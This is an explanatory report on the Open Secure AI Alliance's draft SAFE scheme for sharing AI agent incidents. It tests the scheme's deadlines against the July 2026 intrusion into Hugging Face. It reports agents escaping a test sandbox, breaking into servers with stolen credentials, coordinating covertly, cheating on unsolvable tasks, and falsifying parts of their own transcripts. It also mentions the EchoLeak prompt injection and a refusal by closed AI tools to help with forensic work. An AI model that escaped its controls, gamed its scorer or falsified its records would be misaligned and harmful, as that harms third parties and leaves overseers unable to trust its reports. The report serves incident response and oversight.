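# SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's proposal for sharing AI agent incidents

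## What SAFE is and how it came about

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed scheme for reporting and learning from security incidents that AI systems cause. A company that joined would file a confidential report when an AI system it runs broke into someone else's computers, exposed confidential information or nearly caused such harm, and it would warn the organisations affected. SAFE would then search the reports for safeguards that keep failing and publish guidance on how to fix them. SAFE is not known to be running yet. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations that the chipmaker Nvidia launched in July 2026, published SAFE as a draft for public comment on 4 August 2026. The draft is not binding on anyone, including those who wrote it.

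Contributors from Nvidia, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firm CrowdStrike, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the software company Red Hat wrote the first version of SAFE with other members of the alliance, according to the Linux Foundation's announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, is running the consultation. Its announcement concerns "AI security incidents" in general and never mentions AI agents, while Nvidia's post of the same day, *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, is about incidents with agents throughout. Muncaster (2026) also noticed this difference in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Nvidia's narrower description is the better guide, since most of the events that members would have to report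 are actions that only an agent can take.

### Agents, harnesses and traces

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an AI agent when software called a harness connects it to tools, so that its text can trigger actions on a computer, such as running a program or logging in to a database. The harness sends the model a task and some context, checks the reply for a request to use a tool, carries out that request and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finishes or something stops it.

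Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its billing program charges some customers twice. The harness passes the model the complaint and a list of tools. The model requests a file, the harness returns the contents, and the model then requests a query of the customer database. If the password stored in the harness also opens a supplier's database, the model's next request may go there, and controls outside the model determine whether it succeeds. Nvidia's post compares the model to a brain and the harness to the body that acts for it. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* emphasizes the harness more, as the part that determines how an agent behaves in practice, and adds that several small models in a well-designed harness have often outperformed a single larger one in recent evaluations.

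This is why the alliance talks about the security of a whole "stack" and not only of the model. Its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists layers in which the harness can only request an action, and a separate enforcement layer allows, narrows or blocks that action at the system it would affect. Below that are the means to isolate the agent, take away its access and undo what it did. An incident can start with a fault in any of these layers, and a company that examined only its model would leave most of them unchecked.

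An agent trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent read, decided and did. Traces would be SAFE's main evidence, and some companies already collect them on a large scale. Uber has released parts of a system that reconstructs the chain from the user's prompt through the model's reasoning and tool use to the outcome. Nvidia says the system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, thinks of the harness as a flight recorder because everything the agent does is visible from there. Unlike a flight recorder, though, the harness also carries out the agent's actions, so a fault in it may cause the incident that its logs are meant to explain.

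### From the alliance's launch to the draft

The alliance and its draft both appeared within two weeks of the first of two disclosures about AI models misbehaving during tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and taken test answers from Hugging Face's servers. Nvidia and its partners launched the alliance on 27 July. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that three models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

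The alliance's launch statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, mainly argues for open AI models and open security tools, which any defender can inspect, alter and run on its own machines. Its main example is the Hugging Face intrusion, in which closed AI tools refused to help with the forensic work and the company used an open model to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The statement also urges governments not to place blanket restrictions on open models, but it does not mention an exchange for incident reports. The alliance proposed SAFE eight days later, on 4 August, the day that Black Hat, a large annual security conference, opened in Las Vegas.

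SAFE was published as a Request for Comments (RFC), an unfinished document released to collect objections and changes. The name can mislead because it comes from the engineering notes of the early internet, and some documents in that older series are settled standards on which the internet runs. SAFE's RFC is a text file in a public folder on GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit code together. Anyone with an account can open an "issue" to discuss the text or submit a "pull request" to propose a rewording, which the maintainers may accept or refuse. The Linux Foundation presented the text as a way to start a discussion, not as a finished specification. The phrase "would agree to report" in news coverage therefore describes what a company would take on if the alliance adopted the wording unchanged and the company then chose to join.

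On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that the alliance was moving to the Foundation, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) and The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. The Linux Foundation (2026) also issued a newswire release about the move on 14 September, so some accounts may give that date. The Foundation had been a partner in the alliance since the launch and had hosted the consultation on SAFE from its first day, so the move changed less for the draft than the headlines might suggest, though its effect on Nvidia's influence is a separate question.

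### The problem the drafters describe

The drafters argue that companies investigate AI incidents internally and the lessons stay there. In its announcement, the Linux Foundation wrote that there is "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI failures in confidence, spotting the ones that recur and turning them into guidance. The qualifier "broadly adopted" is needed because other bodies do collect AI incidents. Red Hat has also complained that insights are trapped inside individual enterprises. These claims come from SAFE's own sponsors, and the Foundation's announcement offers no figures or cases to support them.

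However, the complaint has support from GovAI, a research organisation that has no part in drafting SAFE. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that current reporting regimes do not reliably ensure that serious AI incidents are reported, investigated independently or used to improve safety across the industry. It notes that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that rogue agents had breached. GovAI's diagnosis goes further than the alliance's, because a company that shares its own account of an incident with its peers deals with the secrecy but not with the lack of independent investigation.

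The drafters' description fits the best-known incidents only in part, since OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of theirs within weeks. It fits less dramatic incidents better. Justin Philip Flores, commenting under an article on the technology site CircleID, recalled ROME, an agent built at the Chinese company Alibaba that got out of its training environment. A cloud firewall caught the activity, which the team first assumed was an ordinary security breach. They traced it to their agent only when they matched the firewall's timestamps against the agent's training traces. By Flores's account, they reported the episode as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, and the press missed it for months. Another team that saw the same firewall alerts in the meantime would have had little reason to suspect its own agent.

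Near misses are even harder for outsiders to learn about. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be SAFE's most valuable material, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, but other companies with similar systems need to know about that pattern. The argument is plausible, though it depends on companies noticing their near misses. Flores claims that Anthropic did not search its logs until after OpenAI's public disclosure.

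### Why "threat intelligence" is a misleading label

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their traces that helps others defend themselves. A typical item is an indicator, such as the internet address behind an attack or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. If one bank finds a malicious file on its machines and shares the fingerprint, other banks can search their own machines for the file the same afternoon. Security companies have traded such information for years.

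Much of the coverage has described SAFE as a way to share threat intelligence. Muncaster's headline does so, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* describes the aim as turning incidents and near misses into "actionable threat intelligence". Nvidia encouraged this reading in its post of 4 August, which moves almost directly from a summary of SAFE to the benefits of sharing threat intelligence.

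According to Axios, SAFE members would report cases in which an AI system gets into a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator has begun to suspect that it has no permission. Most of this is about what a member's own AI system did to other people. The bank in the example is a victim passing on evidence against a stranger, whereas a company reporting to SAFE would be giving evidence about itself, perhaps before the organisation it harmed had worked out who was responsible. This is much more to ask, and a habit of sharing indicators is weak evidence that companies will do it.

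The information is also useful to others in a different way. When an agent uses access that it should never have had, Krell said, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". There is also no fingerprint to search for, because the same agent may behave differently on the next run. The useful lesson is usually about a control failure, meaning a safeguard that was missing, that did not work or that the agent got around. Virtualization & Cloud Review reports that one remedy in the draft is to block all of an agent's outgoing network connections by default. A company can do this without knowing anything about who was involved in the original incident. SAFE might also publish detection rules, which are a staple of threat intelligence, but these would be a product of the scheme, not something that members must report.

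The position of a member attacked by somebody else's agent is less clear. The agent's operator would have to warn the member as an affected organisation, but only if the operator had joined SAFE. Published accounts of the draft do not describe a duty on the victim to report the attack. They do not rule out a voluntary report either, and the general aim of collecting "AI incidents and near misses" is broad enough to include one. Hugging Face belongs to the alliance and OpenAI does not, so if SAFE's membership matched the alliance's, the victim of July's intrusion would be the only party to it in the scheme. Criminals who deliberately use agents to attack companies will not file reports, so companies would still rely on ordinary threat intelligence for warnings about them.

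### Where the proposal stands

The last firmly dated evidence of SAFE's status is from 2 September 2026, when Virtualization & Cloud Review still described it as a proposed framework and the alliance's home page listed it as the "Current Request for Comments", with a link for comments. No announcement of a revised draft, a formal adoption or a working channel for reports has surfaced between then and early December. The text is a file on GitHub, so small changes to its wording may have gone unannounced, but a launch would be harder to miss.

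The draft had no launch date and no way to file a report. It seems to include a pilot phase, which Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who read the proposal, mentions in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He argues that countries far from the founding companies should have equal access to the pilot, because the categories and working relationships will have taken shape by the time it ends. There is no sign that a pilot has begun. Cybersecurity Dive wrote in August that it was unclear how much traction the guidelines would get among policymakers or AI companies, and nothing public since then has settled the question.

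## Which events members would report and what evidence they would keep

SAFE members would have a duty to report events in which an AI system they operate gets into systems or data that belong to someone else. The Linux Foundation intends the same process to apply to open and proprietary AI. The definition of these events will largely determine how many reports SAFE receives. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) makes this point about incident reporting in general, and calls for "clearly scoped definitions" based on evidence about harms. The Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, adds that not every incident needs a report.

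### The reportable events

Axios describes three kinds of event that members would agree to report, and the draft reportedly covers escapes from controls as well:

- Unauthorised access to a third party's system, or disruption of it. For example, a parts dealer's agent is checking delivery dates and logs in to a haulier's system with a password it found in an old email.
- An escape from a boundary that affects a third party. The boundary may be a sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely), a network, an identity, a policy or a limit on tools. For example, an agent finds a way out of a test network and overloads a stranger's website.
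- Access to a third party's confidential information. This does not require a break-in. An agent summarising a shared folder might open a supplier's salary file that somebody had put there by mistake.
- Continued probing of a live target after the operator suspects that the target is out of bounds. For example, an engineer notices that one of the addresses an agent is scanning may belong to another company, and lets the scan run overnight.

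One incident can fall under several of these categories. In July's Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models both escaped a sandbox and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to gain unauthorised access, according to SiliconANGLE.

Continued probing is the only reportable event that depends on what the operator suspects. An operator that watches its agents closely will therefore have to report sooner than one that rarely checks them. If the probing succeeds, the operator must report the access anyway, so only failed attempts that nobody at the operator questioned fall outside the requirement.

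The words "third party" also exclude many incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system until the machine no longer worked. This would not be reportable because the user owned the machine. In *SAFE Explained*, Brandon James Allen, head of cyber defence at the security company Mitiga, argues that SAFE's scope should go beyond third-party harm because most AI activity happens inside a company's own systems. Mitiga sells tools for monitoring that activity, but he has a point, because the missing safeguard that let an agent ruin its owner's computer could let another agent ruin a customer's. The narrower scope does keep the number of reports down, and it fits SAFE's aim of warning affected organisations.

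### Which near misses count

Members would report what Axios calls "certain near misses". Published accounts of the draft do not specify which ones, and this is probably the largest gap in what is known about its definitions.

Counting every blocked action as a near miss would produce far too many reports. Uber has 200,000 agent sessions a day. If one in 10,000 ended with a blocked attempt to reach an outside system, Uber alone would have 20 near misses a day, and most would show only that a firewall had worked.

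A better test for reporting an event might be whether the operator's own safeguards stopped the agent. If an agent tries to open a supplier's database and its operator's firewall blocks the connection, the operator learns little. But if the agent reaches the supplier's login page and fails only because the password has expired, none of the operator's safeguards stopped it. Other companies could learn from the second event, and the supplier would want to know about it.

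GovAI wants mandatory reporting regimes to cover near misses too, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. SAFE's reported definitions don't exempt models still in testing, so the draft already seems to match what GovAI wants from the law on that point.

### Why intent and simulation do not matter

According to a passage of the draft that Axios quotes, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A member would report a break-in whether its agent had misread an instruction, an outsider had tricked the agent, or an employee had deliberately sent it there. The affected organisation's work is much the same in each case, since it has to find out what the agent accessed and block the route it used.

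Because the duty to report does not depend on intent, a company also cannot delay its report until it has determined intent. A company can often establish within days that its agent entered a system, but the reason may take months to work out or remain unclear. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action.

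Under the draft, a belief that the environment was simulated may likewise help to explain an incident, but the member would still have to report it. Several of this summer's incidents began in tests. SiliconANGLE reported that one of the attacks Anthropic's models made during evaluations spread to a real cybersecurity company's infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a Meta model that reached another company's systems through a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm. People running such tests may sincerely believe that every target is fake, so an exemption for sincere belief would remove some of the best-known cases from SAFE.

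The quoted sentence does not specify whose belief matters. A model may treat a target as fake because its prompt describes an exercise, or staff may think the network is closed when it is not. Members would have to report both, but the first problem calls for changes to the model or its instructions, and the second for a check on the network before each test. The Meta case also raises the question of who should report, because Meta built the model and another firm ran the test. If the operator is whoever runs the system, the testing firm would report, although Meta would know more about why the model acted as it did.

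### Three invented cases

While filling gaps in candidates' records, a recruitment firm's agent logs in to a university's system with a former employee's password and downloads 3,000 student files. The firm deletes the files the same afternoon. The incident is still clearly reportable, both as unauthorised access and as access to confidential information, despite the quick deletion and harmless purpose.

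A furniture maker's agent overwrites the company's stock list, and the factory stands idle for a day. However much money the company lost, it would have nothing to report to SAFE, because the agent didn't touch anyone else's systems or data.

The third case is harder to classify. A retailer asks an agent to test the security of a copy of its website. An old setting in the copy points to a live payment company, and the agent sends that company 400 login attempts, all of which fail. An engineer sees an alert at two o'clock, thinks "that's probably still the test copy", and stops the agent at three after checking. The agent gained no access and is unlikely to have disrupted anything. Whether this was continued probing depends on whether the engineer's "probably" at two o'clock amounts to suspicion. The case would be a good near miss under the test suggested above, because only the payment company's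 defences kept the agent out, but the draft's rule for near misses is unknown. A cautious member would report it, but a member whose lawyers read the definitions narrowly might not, and SAFE would have difficulty proving them wrong without a record of what the engineer thought.

### What members would preserve

After a reportable event, a member would have to preserve evidence. Axios lists prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), published by a company that builds web agents, counts nine categories and adds human approvals to the items Axios lists. The draft reportedly also covers logs, configurations, versions, affected artefacts and a timeline, and the number of categories depends on how these items are grouped. The table applies the list to the billing agent described earlier, which used a stored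 password to enter a supplier's database.

| Evidence | Question it answers | In the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What did people, or text the agent read, tell it to do? | Did a customer's complaint contain hidden instructions? |
| Agent trace | In what order did it act, and what reasons did the model write down? | When did the supplier's database first come up? |
| Tool calls | What exactly did it do, and with what result? | Which queries did it run? |
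| Logs | Do records from other systems agree with the trace? | Does the firewall show the same connections? |
| Configurations | Which safeguards were on? | Could the agent connect to any address? |
| Versions | Which model, harness and tools took part? | Do other companies use the same combination? |
| Identities | Whose account did the agent use? | Its own, or an employee's? |
| Permissions and credentials | What could that account reach, and who allowed it? | Why did one password open two companies' databases? |
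| Human approvals | Did a person agree to the step, and on what information? | Did someone approve a query without seeing which database it would go to? |
| Affected artefacts | What did the agent read, change or leave behind? | Which supplier records did it copy? |
| Timeline | When did each thing happen, and who knew? | How long did the agent run after the first alert? |

Investigators mostly find control failures by comparing several of these items. The prompt shows that the billing agent needed one database, the permissions show that it could open two, and the configuration shows that nothing blocked the second connection. With only the prompt and the trace, an investigator might blame the model for a mistake that a separate password would have made harmless.

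The artefacts an agent leaves behind also matter to people outside the company. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, after agents in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute acted against real targets, the institute worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove the agents' artefacts, suspend an account and notify affected users. The firm advises companies to check now whether their logs can reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts, approvals and leftover artefacts. This list is very close to SAFE's, though the firm wrote it to help clients manage their own risk.

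### The harness as a flight recorder

Nvidia expects companies to be able to supply this evidence because prompts, tool requests and results all pass through the harness, which Boitano compared to a flight recorder. A harness that saves them can provide much of the listed evidence without extra equipment. Boitano told Axios that cybersecurity experts with access to these records after an accident could better determine which controls the industry needs.

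The comparison with a flight recorder explains the idea well but makes the evidence sound more complete than it is. Aviation regulators specify what a flight recorder must capture, and manufacturers build it to survive a crash. But each company decides what its harness saves, and an agent with broad access to the machine might be able to alter the file. The harness can also record only part of what happens in the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent operating a web browser, in which the agent's logs may not show that somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The firewall and database logs on SAFE's list are therefore important as an independent check.

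Boitano's analogy also combines two separate parts of aviation safety. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the model for SAFE, mainly collects written accounts from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers, while flight recorders are mostly a tool for accident investigators. SAFE would need written accounts as well as recorded data, because a trace of the retailer's agent would not show what the engineer thought at two o'clock.

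### How the list compares with research and standards

Ezell and colleagues listed the possible causes of an incident, then identified the information that could confirm them. They group causes into system factors, such as training data or a faulty harness; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page or excessive access to tools; and "cognitive errors", their term for observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Within the logs, only the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps help investigators examine all three groups of causes.

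Most of SAFE's list also appears in Ezell and colleagues' recommendations. SAFE gives more prominence to human approvals, which suits a scheme meant to find failed safeguards. Ezell and colleagues go further than SAFE on the model and tools, and would have companies record changes to each model version and harness, as well as the state of a tool before, during and after the agent used it. For serious incidents, they also want investigators to have access to the same model version and running environment so that they can reconstruct what happened. Published accounts of SAFE mention no similar access. SAFE's evidence would probably be enough to show that an agent had too much access, but less often enough to show why the model used it.

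Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues point out that public advisories left out the details that would show how and why the agent complied. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's reasoning and a history of changes to its defences. SAFE's list includes prompts and traces, which would supply much of this. It also includes "versions", which might cover the history of changes, depending on how the alliance defines the word.

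*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting format for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It draws 88 possible criteria from four existing sources and keeps 29, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. None of the criteria specifically covers tool calls, permissions or credentials, partly because the format is for anyone who knows of an incident, including users and victims who could not obtain this information.

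At the OECD's request, a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC is turning that format into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870. Michael Garris, who edits the standard, describes a working draft in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* with 36 data elements in five categories, the largest of which concerns the harm. He gives October 2027 as the target date, and ISO still lists the project as under development. The standard will not settle when to report an incident, who should report it or who should receive the report. SAFE's drafters have tried to answer these questions, so the two could be used together. SAFE could use the standard's fields for the summary of each report, which would let others count its incidents alongside their own, and use its own longer evidence list for investigations.

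The OECD and ISO definitions of an incident are based on harm, and ISO's includes events that "can result in harm". SAFE's definitions are based on a boundary that the AI system crossed. A chatbot that persuaded a patient to stop taking a necessary medicine would be an incident for the OECD, but it would not be reportable to SAFE because the chatbot did not enter anyone's system. An agent that logged in to a stranger's server, looked at some file names and left would be reportable to SAFE, but the OECD might class it only as a hazard, its term for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Adding the two sets of totals together would therefore be misleading.

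### Events that leave no evidence

On published accounts, the event itself creates the duty to report, so a member that knew of a break-in would have to report it even if its logs were empty. TinyFish therefore overstates the effect of a list of required evidence when it objects that the list also determines which incidents exist, because an event without that evidence becomes "institutionally invisible". But a company with poor logs is less likely to know about a break-in. A firewall, not the agent's own records, first revealed the escape of Alibaba's ROME agent. A company that keeps few records will also have less to hand over and explain, which gives members a reason to keep fewer records even though the scheme depends on them.

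Failures to act are even harder to notice. Allen notes that an incident is sometimes an action the AI system did not take. For example, an agent that never tries to revoke a dismissed employee's access makes no tool call, so an investigator would have to know what the agent was supposed to do to notice that anything was missing.

According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE's reviews would cover the whole operating stack, including monitoring, so reviewers could treat missing logs as a control failure and recommend better logging. However, this would help only after someone had noticed an event. Published accounts describe a duty to preserve evidence afterwards, but no minimum for what members must record beforehand. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970, a final draft standard with common requirements for recording events in AI systems. SAFE could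 require members to follow it.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, suggests that companies ask how much of the evidence SAFE requires they could produce if an agent had gone rogue yesterday. He sees the gaps as a rough plan for improving their monitoring over the next one or two years. If he is right about the timing, many companies could not meet the requirements when they joined.

### The cost of keeping prompts and credentials

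More complete records also give attackers more to steal. Prompts may contain medical details, customer complaints or unreleased plans. If an agent copied a third party's confidential files, its trace may contain those files, and an operator that preserved the trace would be keeping data it should never have had. The affected organisation might reasonably want that copy destroyed. Preserved records may also become evidence in a lawsuit, as TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out.

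Credentials are the clearest danger, since anyone who finds a stored password that still works can repeat the intrusion. Investigators rarely need the password itself, but they do need to know which credential the agent used, who issued it, what it gave access to and when it stopped working. A member could cancel the password at once and keep only those details. Reports about the draft mention "credentials" without specifying whether keeping only those details would be enough, and the alliance should clarify this.

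As a compromise for the rest, Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the complete ones for a limited period, or longer if an investigation needs them. They noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under the 30-day default, an operator that discovered an intrusion in the sixth week after it happened might find that its model supplier had already deleted the relevant records. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. Those customers would have to rely on records from their own harness, which may never have received the model's full reasoning.

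SAFE's reports would be confidential, and TinyFish notes that one of the draft's design principles is de-identification, which means removing details that reveal who filed a report or whom it concerns. Both measures apply to information after SAFE receives it. Members would also keep complete records on their own machines, and published accounts mention no storage period, redaction standard or security requirement for them. The accounts also do not make clear how much of these records SAFE's analysts could demand to see.

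## The reporting deadlines, applied to the Hugging Face intrusion

After a reportable event, a SAFE member would have to warn some people immediately and report to others over the following three months. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive together report most of the proposed schedule. The 14-day advisory and the weekly updates come from other published accounts of the draft.

| Deadline | Recipient | What the member provides | Reported exceptions |
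|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | The affected organisation | A warning | None |
| 72 hours | Customers whose data was exposed | Notice of the exposure | The exposure must be "credible" |
| Four business days | SAFE | An initial confidential report | None |
| 14 days | Customers more widely | An advisory | Only where warranted |
| 30 days | The public | A preliminary factual report and an analysis of the control failures | "When appropriate", and subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints" |
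| 90 days | Not specified | The status of the repairs | None |
| Every week | Not specified | Machine-readable updates | Only while material risk remains |

Machine-readable updates follow a fixed format, so another company's security software could act on them before anyone had read them. The Linux Foundation says SAFE respects existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, so the schedule would not replace them. For example, a member whose contract promised to notify a customer within 24 hours would still have to do so.

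The July intrusion into Hugging Face is a good test case for these deadlines because both companies and an outside investigator have published dated accounts of it.

### How the intrusion unfolded

The intrusion began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Some of the models' usual safeguards were switched off, and each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got onto the internet from 8 July and found Hugging Face users' login credentials there. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13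 hours.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", after an AI-assisted system for sorting security alerts had connected several signals. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told the police. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, although it was still working out whether the agents had reached any customer data.

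Hugging Face's responders did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it, and they had none of the operator's records. The company later published a technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The timeline depends on agent logs that the company recovered during its response from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Those logs yielded about 17,600 actions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on Saturday 11 July. Without this lucky find, Hugging Face would have had to reconstruct the attack from its own platform's logs.

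OpenAI had the records and had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal software service, responders found that the service had an administrator-level compromise. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

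On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI started a new investigation after an alert about unusual activity on its own network. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. The companies compared their findings and realised that they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced its part in it the next day.

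### What METR found

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

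Many of these agents had a task that could not be solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

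METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale. This is still a problem for SAFE because its main evidence would be agent traces, and it makes independent records, such as Hugging Face's own logs, more valuable.

METR's investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and there was so much material that they relied on AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable" to read much of it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the redactions did not affect its conclusions except where noted. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Some of the key findings in that account were checked by outside advisers, including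 CrowdStrike, which helped draft SAFE.

### The schedule counted from 16 July

Suppose SAFE had been running in July, OpenAI had been a member, and the reporting periods had started when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

| Deadline | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | – | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection |
| 72 hours | 19 July | Hugging Face had advised its users on 16 July; OpenAI did not yet know of its role |
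| Four business days | 22 July | OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July |
| 14 days | 30 July | Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July; OpenAI added updates on 28 and 29 July |
| 30 days | 15 August | OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August |
| 90 days | 14 October | OpenAI's report of 26 August listed finished and planned repairs |

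OpenAI would have been able to report to SAFE with a day to spare, but this owed a lot to luck. The 19 July alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI says that attack was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network that weekend, the company might not have known by 22 July that it had anything to report.

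The 72-hour deadline is harder to apply because it is unclear whose customers are meant. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face's customers were exposed, and Hugging Face's technical timeline records that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI could hardly have written to those customers within 72 hours, since it would first have needed Hugging Face to identify them. In most cases an operator can only warn the affected organisation, which then has to warn its customers, so any delay in the first warning also delays the second.

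In an update of 28 July to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It promised to "continue to notify service owners directly", which suggests that it had still not told some of them eight days after learning of its role. These owners would probably also count as affected organisations under SAFE, but "as soon as possible" is a loose standard for judging whether eight days was too long.

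Whether OpenAI met the 30-day deadline depends on what a preliminary report has to contain. Its statement of 21 July made a fair start by naming one of the two models, describing the test and outlining the route to Hugging Face. AI executives were still pressing for more, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The Black Hat talk added much more detail. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used the video to list events from May onwards, including badly configured accounts and the July outage. His list omits the team that saw unauthorised internet access in May and the decision in June to let the run continue. OpenAI described both in its report of 26 August, 11 days after the deadline. By the deadline, a reader could have known a good deal about the software flaws but much less about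 the human decisions that gave the agents more time.

OpenAI could have invoked all three of the security, legal and investigative exceptions to justify reporting late. In August it was working with a supplier to fix newly discovered flaws, had retained outside lawyers and was still investigating. Most serious incidents will involve similar circumstances, so the 30-day deadline will bind members mainly in minor cases unless the alliance narrows the exceptions or requires a member that uses one to give a new date.

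A status report at the 90-day deadline, in mid-October, would have had to show which of OpenAI's repairs were finished. OpenAI's report already separates completed repairs from planned ones. By late July the company had shut down the family of models behind most of the attack and removed the compromised software service from its test environment. It was still building a tool to halt evaluations across the company and working out which kinds of agent behaviour should trigger an escalation.

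Neither company published anything like SAFE's weekly updates. OpenAI's updates of 28 and 29 July were written for people to read, and three weeks passed between its talk and its report. The models no longer posed a risk by then, but they had found flaws in a product that other companies also use. A short weekly notice listing which versions were safe would have been more useful to those companies than a long narrative in late August. Published accounts of the draft do not define "material risk" or specify who decides that it has ended.

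### When the clock starts

The reported schedule gives the length of each period but not when it starts. Cybersecurity Dive's phrase "credible exposure" suggests that the 72 hours begin once a member has credible evidence that data was exposed. There is no such hint for the other deadlines. The starting point matters, as the dates for the July intrusion show.

| The clock starts with | 72 hours | Four business days | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
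|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 July | 16 July | 25 July | 10 August | 9 October |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 19 July | 22 July | 30 July | 15 August | 14 October |
| OpenAI's security alert, 19 July | 22 July | 23 July | 2 August | 18 August | 17 October |
| OpenAI's discovery of its role, 20 July | 23 July | 24 July | 3 August | 19 August | 18 October |

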